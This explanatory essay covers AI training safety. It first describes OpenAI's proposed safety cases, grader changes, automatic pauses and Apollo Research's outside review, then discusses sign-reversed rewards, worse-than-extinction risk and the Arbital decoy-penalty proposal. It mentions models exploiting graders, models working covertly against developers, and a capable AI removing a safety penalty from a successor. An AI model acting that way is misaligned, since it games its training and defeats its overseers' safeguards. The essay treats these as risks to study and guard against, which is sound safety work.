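On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use them, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

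Parts of the proposal deal with the reward directly. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviewing training data by hand, adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test, and hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, adds that AI agents should find and repair training environments that a model could exploit. Training should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

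The proposal also requires someone from another team to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The dissenting report works somewhat like a second specification, and Knight and Leveson's result suggests the same caution, since colleagues at one company may overlook the same things.

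According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. It had also agreed to let outside organisations examine its training. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. One claim they will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. This is close to checking whether the reward was right, but only for one kind of bad behaviour. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

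A pause limits harm best when the agent's output stays inside the laboratory. GPT-2's explicit text hurt nobody, and the researchers could correct the code and train again. An agent that acts on the internet during training can do damage that restoring an earlier version of the model won't undo, so 30 minutes may be too long for it to run without a pause.

### When the opposite is the worst outcome

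Suppose an AI's objective captured everything people value, and scored a good future at 100, a lifeless universe at 0 and a future full of suffering at −100. If a bug reversed the sign, a capable AI would work towards the suffering. An AI with a random objective, such as making paperclips, would have no reason to do so. It might use up everything people need to live, but that outcome would still score close to 0 on the original scale. Reversing the sign of a good objective could therefore be worse than using a random one, because a full account of what people want also includes what they most want to avoid.

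This argument appears in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment. A hyperexistential risk is a risk of an outcome worse than extinction. GPT-2's reversed reward is a harmless example of the mechanism, since training moved towards the explicit text that labellers rated lowest. If they had rated only the text's cheerfulness, the bug would probably have produced gloomy stories.

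Brian Tomasik makes the related argument in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* that an AI with almost the right values could cause more suffering than one with entirely foreign values. Either a gap in the specification or a reversed sign can cause this. An AI that maximized the number of living people but gave no weight to their welfare might keep vast numbers alive in misery, whereas the paperclip maker would have no reason to keep anyone alive.

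The Arbital article considers adding a decoy to the objective. The AI would maximise U = V + W, where V is what people value and W is a huge penalty for something meaningless, such as pieces of paper printed with a particular string. If the sign of U flips, the AI would fill the universe with these papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. The penalty would have to grow with the number of papers, because otherwise the reversed AI could print one and use the rest of its resources to minimise V.

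The article itself explains why this would probably fail. An AI with the correct sign could see that nobody would make such papers if W didn't single them out, so it would have a reason to remove W from any successor it built. GPT-2's bug, which left the KL penalty working, suggests another weakness. If a bug reversed V but not W, the AI would avoid printing the papers but still cause suffering.

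The article favors giving early systems limited tasks rather than a complete description of human values. Such an AI would avoid all large effects except those its operators had approved, so it would not need information about which effects are worst. The coffee robot already meets this standard, since reversing its whole reward would only leave somebody without a cup of coffee. But language models learn what people fear from their training text, whether or not the reward includes it. Developers also have reason to include the worst outcomes in the reward, because a reward model trained without examples of harmful answers may not give them low scores.

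A complete reversal also probably would not survive until an AI was capable enough to be dangerous. One trusted comparison reveals it, and an AI trained on a reversed reward from the start would do the opposite of what its developers asked in every early test. A change of sign late in training, when the system is already capable, is more worrying, and GPT-2's sign error came from a routine rewrite of working code. Even then, current rewards mostly score answers and completed tasks, so their negation would favour bad answers and failed tasks. The argument would apply in full only if the objective described human values far more completely than today's rewards do.
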